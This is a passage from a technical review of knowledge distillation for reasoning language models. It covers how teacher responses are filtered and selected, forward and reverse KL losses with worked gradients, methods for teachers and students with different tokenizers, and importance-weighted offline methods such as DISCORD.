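Filtering answers did not help much. The team generated 63,200 answers, applied a filter, and trained on 31,600 of those that passed. For mathematics, no filter beat choosing answers at random. A text classifier worked best for code, and keeping the longest answers worked best for science, but in every subject, training on all 63,200 answers did about as well as using the best filter. This suggests that discarding wrong answers may not be worth the loss of data, though the experiment does not show that wrong answers are harmless, because the unfiltered set was twice as large.

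QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team, was the best teacher in all three subjects, even though R1 scored higher on several tests. R1 led by 8 points on GPQA Diamond and by 23 on JEEBench, a set of problems from engineering entrance exams.

The final dataset has 1.2 million examples: 850,000 in mathematics, 250,000 in code and 100,000 in science, all with QwQ-32B as the teacher. The resulting 7-billion-parameter student scored 53% on AIME 2025, compared with 38% for DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size. The two students started from different Qwen models, so the data may not explain the whole difference. The pipeline was tuned step by step for one student, so other choices might work better for a different one.

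### What changed in 2026

In January 2026, Yan and colleagues at Alibaba Cloud followed the same outline but paid more attention to how they sampled the teacher. Their teacher was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, and their student was a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. They filtered out responses that were too long or repetitive, called tools, or lacked the reasoning or the final answer. They do not list a correctness filter.

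In one experiment, Yan and colleagues varied the temperature used to sample mathematics responses. A higher temperature gives more varied text, which the student found harder to predict but learned more from:

| Training responses | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|
| 50,000 at temperature 0.6 | 71.9 |
| 50,000 at temperature 1.0 | 76.1 |
| 100,000 at temperature 1.0 | 78.9 |
| 50,000 at 0.6, then 50,000 at 1.0 | 81.3 |

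The last two rows use the same amount of data. Their scores differ by 2.4 points, less than one of the test's 30 problems is worth, although each score is an average over 64 attempts per problem.

The full recipe used 448,000 samples, including about 13,000 that the student began and the teacher finished. It raised the student's AIME 2025 score from 47.4 to 83.3. The final score is 30 points above the OpenThoughts student's, but because this student already scored well before distillation, the gap is weak evidence about which dataset is better.

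Other work moved from single questions to agentic tasks, in which a model takes many actions to reach a goal. In June 2026, Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues released *OpenThoughts-Agent*, a set of 100,000 examples based on more than 100 ablation experiments. A Qwen3-32B student trained on it averaged 44.8% on seven agentic tests, 3.9 percentage points more than the best earlier model with open training data. Their experiments suggest that task sources and diversity matter, but for ordinary questions, OpenThoughts had found that adding sources lowered scores.

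### Why the strongest teacher is not always the best

QwQ-32B's win over R1 is one example of a wider pattern. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (February 2025), Li, Yue and colleagues trained ten students on two sets of solutions to the same 7,500 mathematics problems. One set had long solutions with the self-checking typical of reasoning models, and the other had short solutions. They averaged the scores over five mathematics tests.

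| Student | Long solutions | Short solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.3 | 43.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.9 | 47.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 73.0 | 59.3 |

Llama students showed the same reversal between 3 and 8 billion parameters. Teacher size mattered less. A 72-billion-parameter teacher was worse than a 3-billion-parameter one for the two smallest Qwen students, by 3.5 and 0.8 points, and better or about equal for the rest. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen student scored 45.9 when trained on one long solution for every four short ones, more than with either kind alone.

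Li, Yue and colleagues conclude that small models lack the capacity to learn from complex reasoning, but their decoding method or the small size of their training set could also explain their results. They tested the students with greedy decoding, which DeepSeek found makes models with long outputs repeat themselves more often, so the test may have put students trained on long solutions at a disadvantage. DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student trained on a hundred times as many samples, many of them long, and reached 83.9 on MATH-500. That student started from a model specialised in mathematics, and Li, Yue and colleagues found that training on long solutions hurt such models less. A small student can evidently learn from long reasoning if it has enough data or background knowledge.

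A larger teacher does not always produce a better student. In *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) paired 11 teachers with five students, using 5,000 mathematics problems and three independent sets of responses per teacher. R1 was not the best teacher for any student. The 3-billion-parameter student scored 34.2 with Qwen3-8B as its teacher and 29.6 with R1. The 14-billion-parameter student scored 77.1 with R1, close to the 77.4 it scored with its best teacher, but only 71.8 with the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

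OpenAI's two gpt-oss models were among the worst teachers in Yang and colleagues' study, yet Yan and colleagues got excellent results from the larger one. Yan and colleagues used far more data and a student that had already learned to follow instructions, while Yang and colleagues started from base models. Teacher rankings from small experiments may therefore not hold for large ones.

### Scoring how well a response suits the student

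If no teacher is best for every student, a developer needs a way to choose one before committing to a full training run. *Tailoring the Curriculum* (2026) describes how to test a proposed measure for making this choice by training the same student on several datasets and checking whether the measure's scores correlate with the student's results.

Perplexity takes the least compute of the checks on mismatch, but it works only moderately well. Its logarithm is the average surprisal, where the surprisal of a token is $-\log \pi_S(y_n \mid x, y_{<n})$. For the Qwen2.5-7B student, responses from Magistral-Small had an average surprisal of 0.55 and led to a score of 47.6. Responses from Qwen3-8B were less predictable, at 0.65, but led to a score of 52.0. Those from gpt-oss-20b had an average surprisal of 1.36 and led to a score of only 42.7. The student learns little from text it can already predict,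 but it also has difficulty learning from very unfamiliar text.

Yang and colleagues combine surprisal with rank, which is a token's position when the student's vocabulary is sorted from most to least likely. Their rank-surprisal ratio for a response is

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\sum_n \min(\text{rank}_n,\, 100)}{\sum_n \text{surprisal}_n}$$

and lower is better. In the arithmetic example, the student gave "add" a probability of 0.75 and "multiply" 0.20. If the teacher's text says "multiply", that token has rank 2 and surprisal 1.61, a ratio of 1.2. The word "add" would have rank 1 and surprisal 0.29, a ratio of 3.5. A bizarre word with rank 500 and probability 0.0001 would count as rank 100 with surprisal 9.2, a ratio of 10.9. The measure thus favours tokens that the student considers plausible but would not usually choose.

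The table shows how strongly several measures correlate in rank with the students' results, averaged over the five students. A value of 1 would mean the measure put all 11 teachers in the right order.

| Measure | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Teacher's number of parameters | 0.01 |
| Teacher's own test score | 0.23 |
| Share of responses with a correct answer | 0.33 |
| Average surprisal | 0.49 |
| Average rank | 0.59 |
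| Rank-surprisal ratio | 0.86 |

The low correlation for correct answers is consistent with OpenThoughts, where filtering answers had little effect. The high correlation for the rank-surprisal ratio deserves some caution because each correlation is based on 11 teachers, and this one falls to 0.70 when rank is capped at 50 instead of 100.

Yang and colleagues tested the ratio more directly by using it to select training data. For each problem, they took 33 responses, three from each teacher, and kept the one with the lowest ratio. The 14-billion-parameter student scored 78.6 when trained on these responses, compared with 70.2 for random selection and 73.4 for selection by lowest surprisal. For four of the five students, training on the selected responses also beat training on the best single teacher's responses, though by no more than 1.2 points.

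Generating 33 responses to keep one takes a lot of compute. Using the ratio to choose a teacher takes much less, because it required only 200 responses from each of six candidates. This method gave three students the best of the six teachers and the other two students the second best. Nearly all of this evidence comes from mathematics, and nobody has yet shown that the ratio works as well for code or general conversation.

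Yan and colleagues' method also selects text that the student would not have written, but it favours responses with many sentences that are much more probable under the teacher than under the student. With 50,000 mathematics responses sampled at temperature 1.0, the method raised the student's AIME 2025 score from 76.1 to 79.2. Developers can also improve the fit by rewriting responses in the student's style.

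### A worked data budget

Suppose a developer wants to distil mathematical reasoning and starts with 60,000 prompts. The figures in this table are invented but realistic in size.

| Step | Share kept | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Collect prompts | – | 60,000 prompts |
| Remove duplicates and test overlap | 83% | 50,000 prompts |
| Sample four responses per prompt | – | 200,000 responses, 1.2 billion tokens |
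| Remove unfinished or malformed responses | 90% | 180,000 responses, 1.01 billion tokens |
| Remove wrong answers | 70% | 126,000 responses, 630 million tokens |
| Train for three passes | – | 1.89 billion tokens processed |

The filters keep 63% of the responses but only 53% of the tokens, because the example assumes wrong and unfinished responses are longer. The teacher generates 1.2 billion tokens, and the developer trains the student on about half of them.

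Filtering removes far fewer records when someone else has already cleaned the data. *Effective Teacher Support for Reasoning Distillation* started with 545,844 records and kept 536,258, which contained 906 million response tokens. Nearly all the discarded records exceeded a length limit of 8,192 tokens.

The correctness filter also shifts the training set toward easy problems. Suppose 40,000 of the 50,000 prompts are easy, and 85% of the well-formed responses to them are correct, while the other 10,000 are hard and only 10% are correct. The overall share of correct responses is still 70%, but only 3,600 of the 126,000 responses that pass the filter answer hard prompts. Hard problems therefore fall from 20% of the prompts to 3% of the training set. This may be one reason why correctness filters helped so little in OpenThoughts.

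If the four attempts are independent, only 31% of the hard prompts get at least one usable response. Sixteen attempts would raise that to 78%, but the teacher would have to generate another 120,000 responses, or at least 720 million tokens.

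## Choosing the loss that compares student and teacher

After collecting the teacher's responses, a developer has to decide what to penalise at each prefix. SFT uses only hard targets. Losses that use soft targets differ in which disagreements between the student and teacher they penalise most.

### SFT as a sampled version of forward KL

At a single position, the SFT loss is $-\log \pi_S(y_n)$, where $y_n$ is the teacher's token. If the teacher drew that token at random from its own distribution, the average loss over all the tokens it could have drawn is

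$$\mathbb{E}_{y_n \sim \pi_T}\big[-\log \pi_S(y_n)\big] = -\sum_v \pi_T(v)\log \pi_S(v) = H(\pi_T) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi_T \,\|\, \pi_S)$$

Forward KL is the cross-entropy between teacher and student minus the teacher's entropy $H(\pi_T)$, which does not depend on the student. SFT on teacher samples therefore minimises forward KL, using one sampled token at each position in place of the teacher's whole distribution.

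This equality holds only on average, and only for text sampled from the teacher's unmodified distribution. Sampling at a temperature below 1, searching for the most likely response, or filtering for correct answers changes the distribution of the training text, and SFT then trains the student toward the changed distribution. Long responses also soon diverge from one another, so the student usually sees only one token at a given position, whereas a soft target would give the probability of every alternative. Wang, Lv Kacuila and colleagues (2026), in *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation*, note that hard and soft targets can produce different models when data is limited and the student is small.

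### The gradient of each KL

Training adjusts the student's logits, and the gradient gives the direction and size of the adjustment. For the softmax function,

$$\frac{\partial \log \pi_S(u)}{\partial z_v} = \mathbf{1}[u=v] - \pi_S(v)$$

where $\mathbf{1}[u=v]$ is 1 if $u$ and $v$ are the same token and 0 otherwise. Forward KL depends on the student only through $-\sum_u \pi_T(u)\log\pi_S(u)$, so

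$$\frac{\partial\, \text{forward KL}}{\partial z_v} = -\sum_u \pi_T(u)\big(\mathbf{1}[u=v]-\pi_S(v)\big) = \pi_S(v)-\pi_T(v)$$

In reverse KL, the student's probabilities also serve as the weights. Changing a logit changes both the weights and the log-ratios, but the effect through the log-ratios sums to zero because the probabilities always add up to 1. The effect through the weights leaves

$$\frac{\partial\, \text{reverse KL}}{\partial z_v} = \pi_S(v)\left[\log\frac{\pi_S(v)}{\pi_T(v)} - \text{reverse KL}\right]$$

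Suppose a prefix has three possible next tokens. The teacher splits its probability between A and B, while the student gives B almost none. Forward KL is 1.59 and reverse KL is 0.69. Training subtracts the gradient from the logits, so a negative gradient raises a token's logit. The last two rows show the student's probabilities after one such update with each gradient.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
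| Teacher | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| Student | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Forward KL gradient | 0.40 | −0.48 | 0.08 |
| Reverse KL gradient | −0.09 | −0.05 | 0.14 |
| Student after a forward KL step | 0.859 | 0.023 | 0.118 |
| Student after a reverse KL step | 0.917 | 0.0097 | 0.073 |

Forward KL changes B's logit the most and more than doubles B's probability. Reverse KL barely changes B's logit, because the gradient contains the factor $\pi_S(B) = 0.01$. It also raises A's probability, although the student already overrates A, because A's log-ratio of 0.59 is slightly below the average of 0.69. The probabilities must sum to one, so A's increase has to be offset by decreases elsewhere, and B's probability falls slightly.

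The same example shows the link between SFT and forward KL. The SFT gradient is (−0.10, 0.01, 0.09) if the teacher writes A, (0.90, −0.99, 0.09) if it writes B, and (0.90, 0.01, −0.91) if it writes C. Weighted by the teacher's probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, these average to (0.40, −0.48, 0.08), the gradient of forward KL.

### Mode-covering and mode-seeking

A mode is a peak in a distribution, such as A or B for this teacher. Researchers call forward KL mode-covering because it penalises a student that misses a peak, and reverse KL mode-seeking because it gives little penalty to a student that covers only one.

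If the student can represent the teacher exactly, both divergences reach zero at the same point, so the labels describe how a limited student compromises. Suppose a student can produce only two distributions at this prefix: (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), which puts nearly all its probability on A, or (0.34, 0.33, 0.33), which spreads it almost evenly. Forward KL is lower for the even spread (0.35 versus 1.57), even though that student writes C a third of the time and the teacher almost never does. Reverse KL is lower for the student that concentrates on A (0.62 versus 0.89), even though that student almost never writes B.

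Experiments show the same trade-off between quality and variety. Piskorz and colleagues found that, among students with similar single-attempt accuracy on an arithmetic puzzle, those trained with forward KL on their own text solved more problems when allowed ten attempts. Agarwal and colleagues found that summaries became less varied as the loss moved from forward to reverse KL. Mode-seeking losses such as reverse KL often gave better summaries when the student sampled at temperature 1, but the gap narrowed at lower temperatures. A developer who plans to use a low temperature thus has less to gain from reverse KL.

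### Why reverse KL can be unstable on teacher text

Each component of the forward KL gradient lies between −1 and 1, but the reverse KL gradient has no such limit. Suppose the student assigns a token a probability of 0.30, while the teacher assigns it one in a billion and gives nearly all its probability to the student's only other candidate. The forward KL gradient on the first token is 0.30. The reverse KL gradient is 4.2, and it grows as the teacher's probability for that token shrinks.

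Teacher text also often contains tokens that the student would rarely choose, like B, and reverse KL does little to raise their probability. The student then trains on prefixes containing B without learning to generate B, so it may never encounter those prefixes when generating its own text. With student text, the prefixes are at least ones the student tends to generate. This is consistent with Piskorz and colleagues' finding that reverse KL was far more sensitive than forward KL to which model wrote the text.

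Many training programs clip gradients, scaling down any update above a set size. Clipping hides part of the problem with reverse KL. When Piskorz and colleagues turned it off, reverse KL became much worse, while forward KL still worked at the larger learning rates.

### Losses between the two

The generalised Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each model with a mixture of both, $m = \beta\pi_T + (1-\beta)\pi_S$:

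$$\mathrm{JSD}_\beta = \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_T \,\|\, m) + (1-\beta)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_S \,\|\, m)$$

The gradients of the generalized Jensen–Shannon divergence behave like those of forward KL when $\beta$ is close to 0 and like those of reverse KL when $\beta$ is close to 1, apart from a scaling factor. Unlike either KL, the divergence stays finite even when the student and teacher assign probability to entirely different tokens. With $\beta = 0.5$ it cannot exceed log 2, or about 0.69, and in the three-token example it is 0.20. The gradients in that example are small, at (0.002, −0.017, 0.015), but token B's is now the largest in magnitude.

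Skewed KL mixes a little of one distribution into the other before comparing them. The forward version, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_T \,\|\, \alpha\pi_T + (1-\alpha)\pi_S)$, mixes some of the teacher into the student. The mixture always contains at least $\alpha$ times the teacher's probability, so no log-ratio can exceed $\log(1/\alpha)$. With $\alpha = 0.1$ that limit is 2.3, and the forward KL in the example falls from 1.59 to 0.75. The reverse version mixes some of the student into the teacher, which puts the same limit on the penalty for a token to which the teacher assigns almost no probability.

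Wang and colleagues compared these losses on fixed teacher responses. They used a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 student with a 7-billion-parameter teacher, and a 1-billion-parameter Llama student with an 8-billion-parameter teacher. The scores below are averages over four reasoning benchmarks.

| Loss | Qwen student | Llama student |
|---|---|---|
| Hard targets (SFT) | 52.5 | 16.4 |
| Forward KL | 51.9 | 23.3 |
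| Reverse KL | 52.9 | 22.8 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 52.8 | 24.8 |
| Skewed forward KL | 51.9 | 23.4 |
| Skewed reverse KL | 51.4 | 23.7 |
| Forward KL and hard targets, fixed mixture | 53.6 | 24.2 |
| Forward KL and hard targets, best adaptive version | 55.2 | 26.3 |

Each student's scores with the five divergences are within about two points of each other, and no divergence is best for both students. In mathematics, however, reverse KL fell well behind, and a 1.5-billion-parameter student averaged 47.7 with it and 53.5 with forward KL.

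### Why mixing hard and soft targets can help

The success of the mixtures is surprising because hard targets have the same average gradient as forward KL, so adding them to a forward KL loss should only add noise. Wang and colleagues found that the mixture made the student match the teacher less closely on teacher prefixes but more closely on the student's own prefixes. They define exposure bias as the average divergence on student prefixes minus the average on teacher prefixes, and the mixture reduced this bias by more than it increased the divergence on teacher prefixes.

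Their explanation divides prefixes into two kinds, Bridges and Gardens. At a Bridge, the next token has to be right. For example, if a solution to 5 + 2 × 3 begins "The first step is to", continuing with "add" makes the answer wrong. At a Garden, several tokens are acceptable, such as "great" or "excellent" in a reply.

To make this precise, they imagine forcing the teacher to write token $a$ at prefix $s$ and letting it continue normally. The sensitivity $\kappa(a \mid s)$ is the resulting rise in the student's average error, per visit to that prefix. A prefix is a Bridge if its sensitivities, summed over the vocabulary, exceed a chosen threshold. Their first theorem puts an upper limit on exposure bias:

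$$\text{exposure bias} \le \mathbb{E}_{s}\left[\sum_a \kappa(a\mid s)\,\big|\pi_S(a\mid s)-\pi_T(a\mid s)\big| + C\Big(\sum_a \big|\pi_S(a\mid s)-\pi_T(a\mid s)\big|\Big)^2\right]$$

The average is over prefixes from the teacher, and $C$ is a constant. A wrong probability counts in proportion to the damage that token would do later, and there is also a general penalty for differing from the teacher.

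The second theorem concerns students near the end of training. Under its assumptions, hard targets give the lower limit at Bridges because they concentrate the student's probability on the teacher's token, while soft targets give the lower limit at Gardens because they preserve the alternatives. Some mixture of the two then has a lower total limit than either alone.

The theorem is weaker support than it may seem, because lowering an upper bound on exposure bias does not necessarily lower the bias itself. It also assumes most of what it is meant to explain, namely that soft targets leave the student underconfident at Bridges and hard targets leave it too narrow at Gardens. Wang and colleagues do have evidence for this pattern, since students trained on hard targets had lower entropy than those trained on soft ones.

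Nobody can compute $\kappa$ exactly for a real language model, so the experiments also include tiny transformers trained on three artificial languages with 64-token vocabularies.

| Artificial task | Exposure bias, hard | Exposure bias, soft | Exposure bias, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | 0.064 | 0.175 | 0.047 |
| Mathematics | 0.032 | 0.148 | 0.026 |
| Code | 0.0281 | 0.0821 | 0.0280 |

The mixture always beat soft targets by a wide margin, but on code it only matched hard targets. The teacher's confidence had rank correlations of at least 0.95 with $\kappa$, largely because the designers had given the scripted teacher high confidence at risky steps and eight interchangeable options at flexible ones.

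For real models, Wang and colleagues used the teacher's confidence or entropy to set the mixture at each token, with more weight on hard targets where the teacher was sure. For the Qwen student, the confidence rule scored 53.8 and the entropy rule 54.3. Reversing the rules lowered the scores to 51.8 and 51.1, so where the hard targets go seems to matter. But a simpler method, regularising output entropy at every position, scored 54.5, close to the best mixture's 55.2, and matched it on one coding student. Much of the benefit may therefore come from changing how sharp the student's distributions are overall.

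The weights also fit the theory only loosely. The entropy rule divides the teacher's entropy by the logarithm of the vocabulary size. With Llama's 128,256 tokens, the teacher split between A and B would get a soft weight of only 0.06, even though this is a clear Garden. The fixed mixture for the Llama student used a soft weight of 0.95. Both the entropy rule and the fixed mixture beat soft targets alone.

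Mixed targets need no text from the student, which makes them much cheaper than on-policy distillation. On four A100 GPUs, a training step took 15 seconds with mixed targets and 148 seconds with on-policy distillation. The accuracy comparison is less one-sided:

| Student and task | Off-policy, soft | Off-policy, mixed | On-policy, soft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, reasoning | 51.9 | 53.5 | 52.8 |
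| Llama-3.2-1B, reasoning | 23.3 | 26.3 | 27.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, code | 53.1 | 55.0 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, code | 46.8 | 48.0 | 49.5 |

On-policy distillation performed best in three of the four settings, even though this version used student text only about 30% of the time. Mixed targets recovered 44% to 76% of its advantage in those three. Adding them to on-policy training raised the average further in all four settings, so the benefits of the two methods do not fully overlap.

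### Full distributions, stored probabilities and samples

Soft targets take far more space than text. For the 630 million response tokens in the worked data budget, storing a distribution over 128,256 tokens at each position would take about 162 terabytes at two bytes per number. Storing only the teacher's 128 most likely tokens, with four more bytes to identify each one, would take 484 gigabytes, and storing 16 would take about 60. The alternative is to run the teacher during training, which raised the time per step from 8.3 to 14.1 seconds in Wang and colleagues' setup.

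A truncated distribution no longer adds up to 1. If the loss ignores the missing tokens, the student can reduce the loss by moving probability away from all of them, including good ones. A safer method combines each model's probability outside the stored list into one residual category. The loss then lowers the missing tokens' probability only if the student gives them more in total than the teacher does, and raises it if the student gives them less.

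*CSD* (Yang, Sreenivas and colleagues, 2026) uses this residual category. Its 1-billion-parameter student averaged 33.84 on five tests with full distributions, 33.59 with the top 128 teacher tokens, and 33.25 with the top 16. Using the top 128 instead of full distributions halved the time per training step. These are single results for one teacher and student, but they suggest that most of the useful information is in a short list of tokens.

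Sampling one token per position saves more memory but adds noise. When the training text comes from the teacher, forward KL can use the token already in the response. For reverse KL, the developer has to draw a token from the student at each teacher prefix and look up the teacher's probability for it. A stored top-$k$ list may not contain that probability. Piskorz and colleagues found that forward KL remained robust with sampled estimates, while reverse KL remained brittle.

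### When the tokenizers differ

All these divergences require both models to use the same tokens, which models from different families usually don't. SFT still works because the student can retokenize the teacher's text, but the teacher's soft targets no longer line up with the student's tokens.

*Towards Cross-Tokenizer Distillation* (Boizard, El Haddad and colleagues, 2024) avoids the problem by using Universal Logit Distillation (ULD), which compares the two models' probabilities without matching their tokens. At each position, ULD sorts each model's probabilities from highest to lowest, pads the shorter list with zeros and adds up the absolute differences. In the three-token example, the sorted lists are (0.50, 0.49, 0.01) and (0.90, 0.09, 0.01), so the distance is 0.80. But a student that gave A, B and C probabilities of 0.01, 0.50 and 0.49 would have a distance of zero, despite almost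 never writing A. ULD therefore keeps the ordinary SFT loss alongside this term to train the student to predict the correct token.

ULD also pairs tokens by position. In an example from *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026), the teacher has one token for "ammonium" and the student has two, "ammon" and "ium". Every later pair therefore covers different text, and the student's last tokens drop out of the comparison.

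*Unlocking On-Policy Distillation for Any Model Family* (Hugging Face, 2025) introduced GOLD, which partly fixes both weaknesses. GOLD groups tokens that cover the same stretch of text and multiplies the probabilities within each group. It uses an ordinary divergence for tokens that exist in both vocabularies and ULD's sorting for the rest. Hugging Face designed it for on-policy training, but it also works on fixed text. In June 2026, the company replaced the grouping code after finding that a start-of-text marker in Llama's tokenizer could misalign an entire sequence. Earlier GOLD results for Llama students with Qwen teachers may therefore be too low.

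Numbers pose a deeper problem because Llama has single tokens for 1,100 two- and three-digit numerals, while Qwen writes each digit separately, so none of them has a match. *X-Token* (Sreenivas, Hanasoge and colleagues, 2026) showed that GOLD harms these numerals in two ways. Its sorting step pairs them with unrelated tokens, and its divergence on matched tokens draws probability away from all unmatched ones. A Llama student trained with GOLD scored 2.56 on GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic, compared with 10.25 after the same training without a teacher. Linking each numeral to its digits, so that "201" corresponds mainly to "2", raised the score to 15.54. When Yang and colleagues later tested GOLD on the same pair with a different alignment method and a Jensen–Shannon loss, the student scored 11.68, so the numerals may not explain the whole drop.

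Two other methods avoid sorting. *Universal Cross-Tokenizer Distillation via Approximate Likelihood Matching* (2025) introduced ALM, which compares only the probability of the text that actually appears with the probability of everything else. CSD also compares alternatives that both models can express, such as the numerals 120 to 129 when the text contains 120. Yang and colleagues tested all five methods on a 1-billion-parameter Llama student, using text from an existing corpus:

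| Method | Qwen3-4B teacher | Phi-4-mini teacher |
|---|---|---|
| ULD | 29.2 | 32.5 |
| ALM | 31.9 | 32.5 |
| GOLD | 31.0 | 35.0 |
| X-Token | 32.5 | 35.2 |
| CSD | 33.8 | 35.8 |

Training on the same text without a teacher scored 30.8, so ULD with the Qwen teacher did worse than using no teacher. A Llama teacher with a matching tokenizer scored only 31.0, which suggests that a better teacher can be worth using even if its tokenizer doesn't match the student's.

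These comparisons leave out the simplest option, SFT on responses that the Qwen or Phi teacher wrote. Boizard and colleagues used SFT on teacher text as their baseline and report better results with ULD, but their tasks were question answering and summarisation. For a reasoning task, a developer would need to run that baseline before adopting a more complicated loss.

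## Correcting the mismatch with fixed teacher data

Changing the loss still leaves the student training on the teacher's prefixes. To reduce the mismatch without having the student generate text during training, a developer can weight parts of the teacher's text differently or change the text before training starts, usually by having the student rewrite it.

### Importance weights

Suppose a developer wants the average of some quantity $f(y)$, such as a loss, over responses the student would write, but only has responses from the teacher. Multiplying and dividing by the teacher's probability gives

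$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_S}[f(y)] = \sum_y \pi_T(y\mid x)\,\frac{\pi_S(y\mid x)}{\pi_T(y\mid x)}\,f(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_T}[w(y)f(y)], \qquad w(y)=\frac{\pi_S(y\mid x)}{\pi_T(y\mid x)}$$

The ratio $w$ is the importance weight, which makes a response count more if the student is more likely than the teacher to write it. The identity is exact as long as the teacher gives nonzero probability to every response the student could write.

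A response's weight is the product of the student-to-teacher probability ratios for all its tokens, so small differences at each token can produce very different weights. If the student's probability is 0.9 times the teacher's at each of 100 tokens, the weight is $0.9^{100}$, or about 0.00003. For a second response of the same length with a ratio of 1.1 at each token, the weight is about 13,800. The second response then counts about 500 million times as much as the first.

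The variance of the weights can grow quickly with response length. Suppose every position has two possible tokens, to which the teacher assigns probabilities 0.5 and 0.5 and the student 0.6 and 0.4. The student-to-teacher ratios are 1.2 and 0.8, so for one token the average weight is 1 and the average squared weight is 1.04. For 100 tokens the average squared weight is $1.04^{100}$, or about 50. By the usual rule of thumb, 10,000 teacher responses then give an estimate only about as precise as 200 responses from the student would. For 500 tokens the average squared weight is about 330 million, and the 10,000 responses are equivalent to less than one.

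Exact weights have another problem when $f$ is the gradient of the ordinary SFT loss. They turn SFT on teacher text into SFT on the student's own text, which on average teaches nothing:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_S}[\nabla\log\pi_S(y\mid x)] = \sum_y\nabla\pi_S(y\mid x) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

If the developer keeps only correct responses, the weighted gradient is proportional to the gradient of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), so the student learns from the correctness filter rather than from the teacher's choices. Soft targets avoid this because the weighted loss is then the basic on-policy distillation loss.

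### Clipping, normalising and token-level weights

Practical methods give up exactness to reduce the variance. Clipping sets a maximum weight, so the average underweights responses that the student is much more likely than the teacher to produce. Length normalisation replaces $w$ with the geometric mean of its per-token ratios, so the two 100-token responses above get weights of 0.9 and 1.1. Dividing by the sum of the weights in a batch fixes their overall scale, but one response can still dominate the average.

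The most common choice is to weight each token by its own ratio. For a loss at position $n$, the exact weight is

$$\underbrace{\prod_{i<n}\frac{\pi_S(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})}{\pi_T(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})}}_{\text{how often the student reaches this prefix}}\;\times\;\underbrace{\frac{\pi_S(y_n\mid x,y_{<n})}{\pi_T(y_n\mid x,y_{<n})}}_{\text{which token it chooses there}}$$

Token-level methods keep only the last factor of the product. This prevents the weights from exploding but also removes the correction for exposure bias, because the prefixes still follow the teacher's distribution.

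### Distribution-corrected offline distillation

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution Corrected Offline Data Distillation for Large Language Models*, apply a bounded token-level weight to reasoning text. Their method, DISCORD, works as follows:

1. A detailed prompt asks the teacher to state the problem, plan, solve, verify and answer. The teacher writes one solution per problem.
2. A filter keeps the solutions with correct final answers.
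3. At each token, the student and teacher probabilities give a weight between 0 and 1.
4. The student trains with the SFT loss, with each token's gradient multiplied by its weight.

In its default form, the weight is

$$r_n = \frac{\pi_S(y_n)}{\pi_S(y_n)+\pi_T(y_n)}$$

where both probabilities depend on the prefix, and the teacher's also depends on the detailed prompt. The update treats $r_n$ as a constant. A temperature setting changes how sharply the weight responds to the ratio, and Zhang and colleagues tuned it separately for each teacher, student and loss.

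This weight has a close relative among the losses already described. If the teacher's tokens come from its unmodified distribution, the average update at a prefix is

$$\sum_v \pi_T(v)\,\frac{\pi_S(v)}{\pi_S(v)+\pi_T(v)}\,\nabla\log\pi_S(v) = -\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_T\,\|\,\tfrac12\pi_T+\tfrac12\pi_S\big)$$

This is a gradient step on skewed forward KL with $\alpha = 0.5$. If the student can match the teacher exactly, doing so still minimizes the loss. For a smaller student, the loss puts less pressure on it than standard forward KL does to cover tokens to which it assigns low probability, because no log-ratio in the loss can exceed log 2. DISCORD is thus closer to changing the loss than to changing which prefixes the student is trained on.

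The main experiment used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 teacher and a 3-billion-parameter student. GKD is the on-policy method of Agarwal and colleagues, and ToDi is an offline method that mixes forward and reverse KL token by token.

| Student | MATH500 | GSM8K | OlympiadBench | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, with the detailed prompt | 60.2 | 81.1 | 29.8 | 35.0 |
| SFT | 58.0 | 83.5 | 31.0 | 32.5 |
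| Forward KL | 59.0 | 83.9 | 30.0 | 32.5 |
| ToDi | 59.2 | 83.1 | 31.2 | 37.5 |
| SFT with DISCORD | 62.6 | 83.0 | 31.7 | 40.0 |
| GKD (on-policy) | 62.8 | 83.6 | 33.0 | 35.0 |

DISCORD nearly matched GKD on MATH500 with 3.1 GPU-hours of training, compared with 49.6 for GKD. But the tests are small. DISCORD's 7.5-point gain over SFT on AMC23 is three problems out of 40, and its 4.6-point gain on MATH500 is 23 out of 500. SFT scored below the untrained student on MATH500, and that drop accounts for about half of DISCORD's gain there.

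The comparison of different weights also suggests that much of the benefit on MATH500 may come from changing the student less. The raw token ratio scored 61.2 and a clipped version 62.0, both close to DISCORD's 62.6. Apart from the effects of filtering and prompting, the raw ratio should produce no update on average, and its score is only a point above the untrained student's.

Zhang and colleagues also measured excess accumulated error. For prefixes of 32 tokens, it was about 32% after either SFT or DISCORD, but at 256 tokens it was 67% after SFT and 39% after DISCORD. This is expected if DISCORD makes the student more robust to its own text. But the measure is a ratio, so DISCORD could also lower it by raising the error on teacher prefixes.

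The SFT students also often failed to stop. On MATH problems that both students solved, 75% of the SFT responses stated more than one final answer, while none of the DISCORD responses did. Zhang and colleagues write that DISCORD preserves instruction following, but they report scores only for mathematics.

### Dynamic Fine-Tuning

DISCORD needs the teacher's probability for each token it wrote. Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), which Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) introduced in *On the Generalization of SFT*, uses only the student's. It scales each token's loss by the student's current probability for that token:

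$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DFT}} = -\sum_n \mathrm{sg}\big[\pi_S(y_n\mid x,y_{<n})\big]\,\log\pi_S(y_n\mid x,y_{<n})$$

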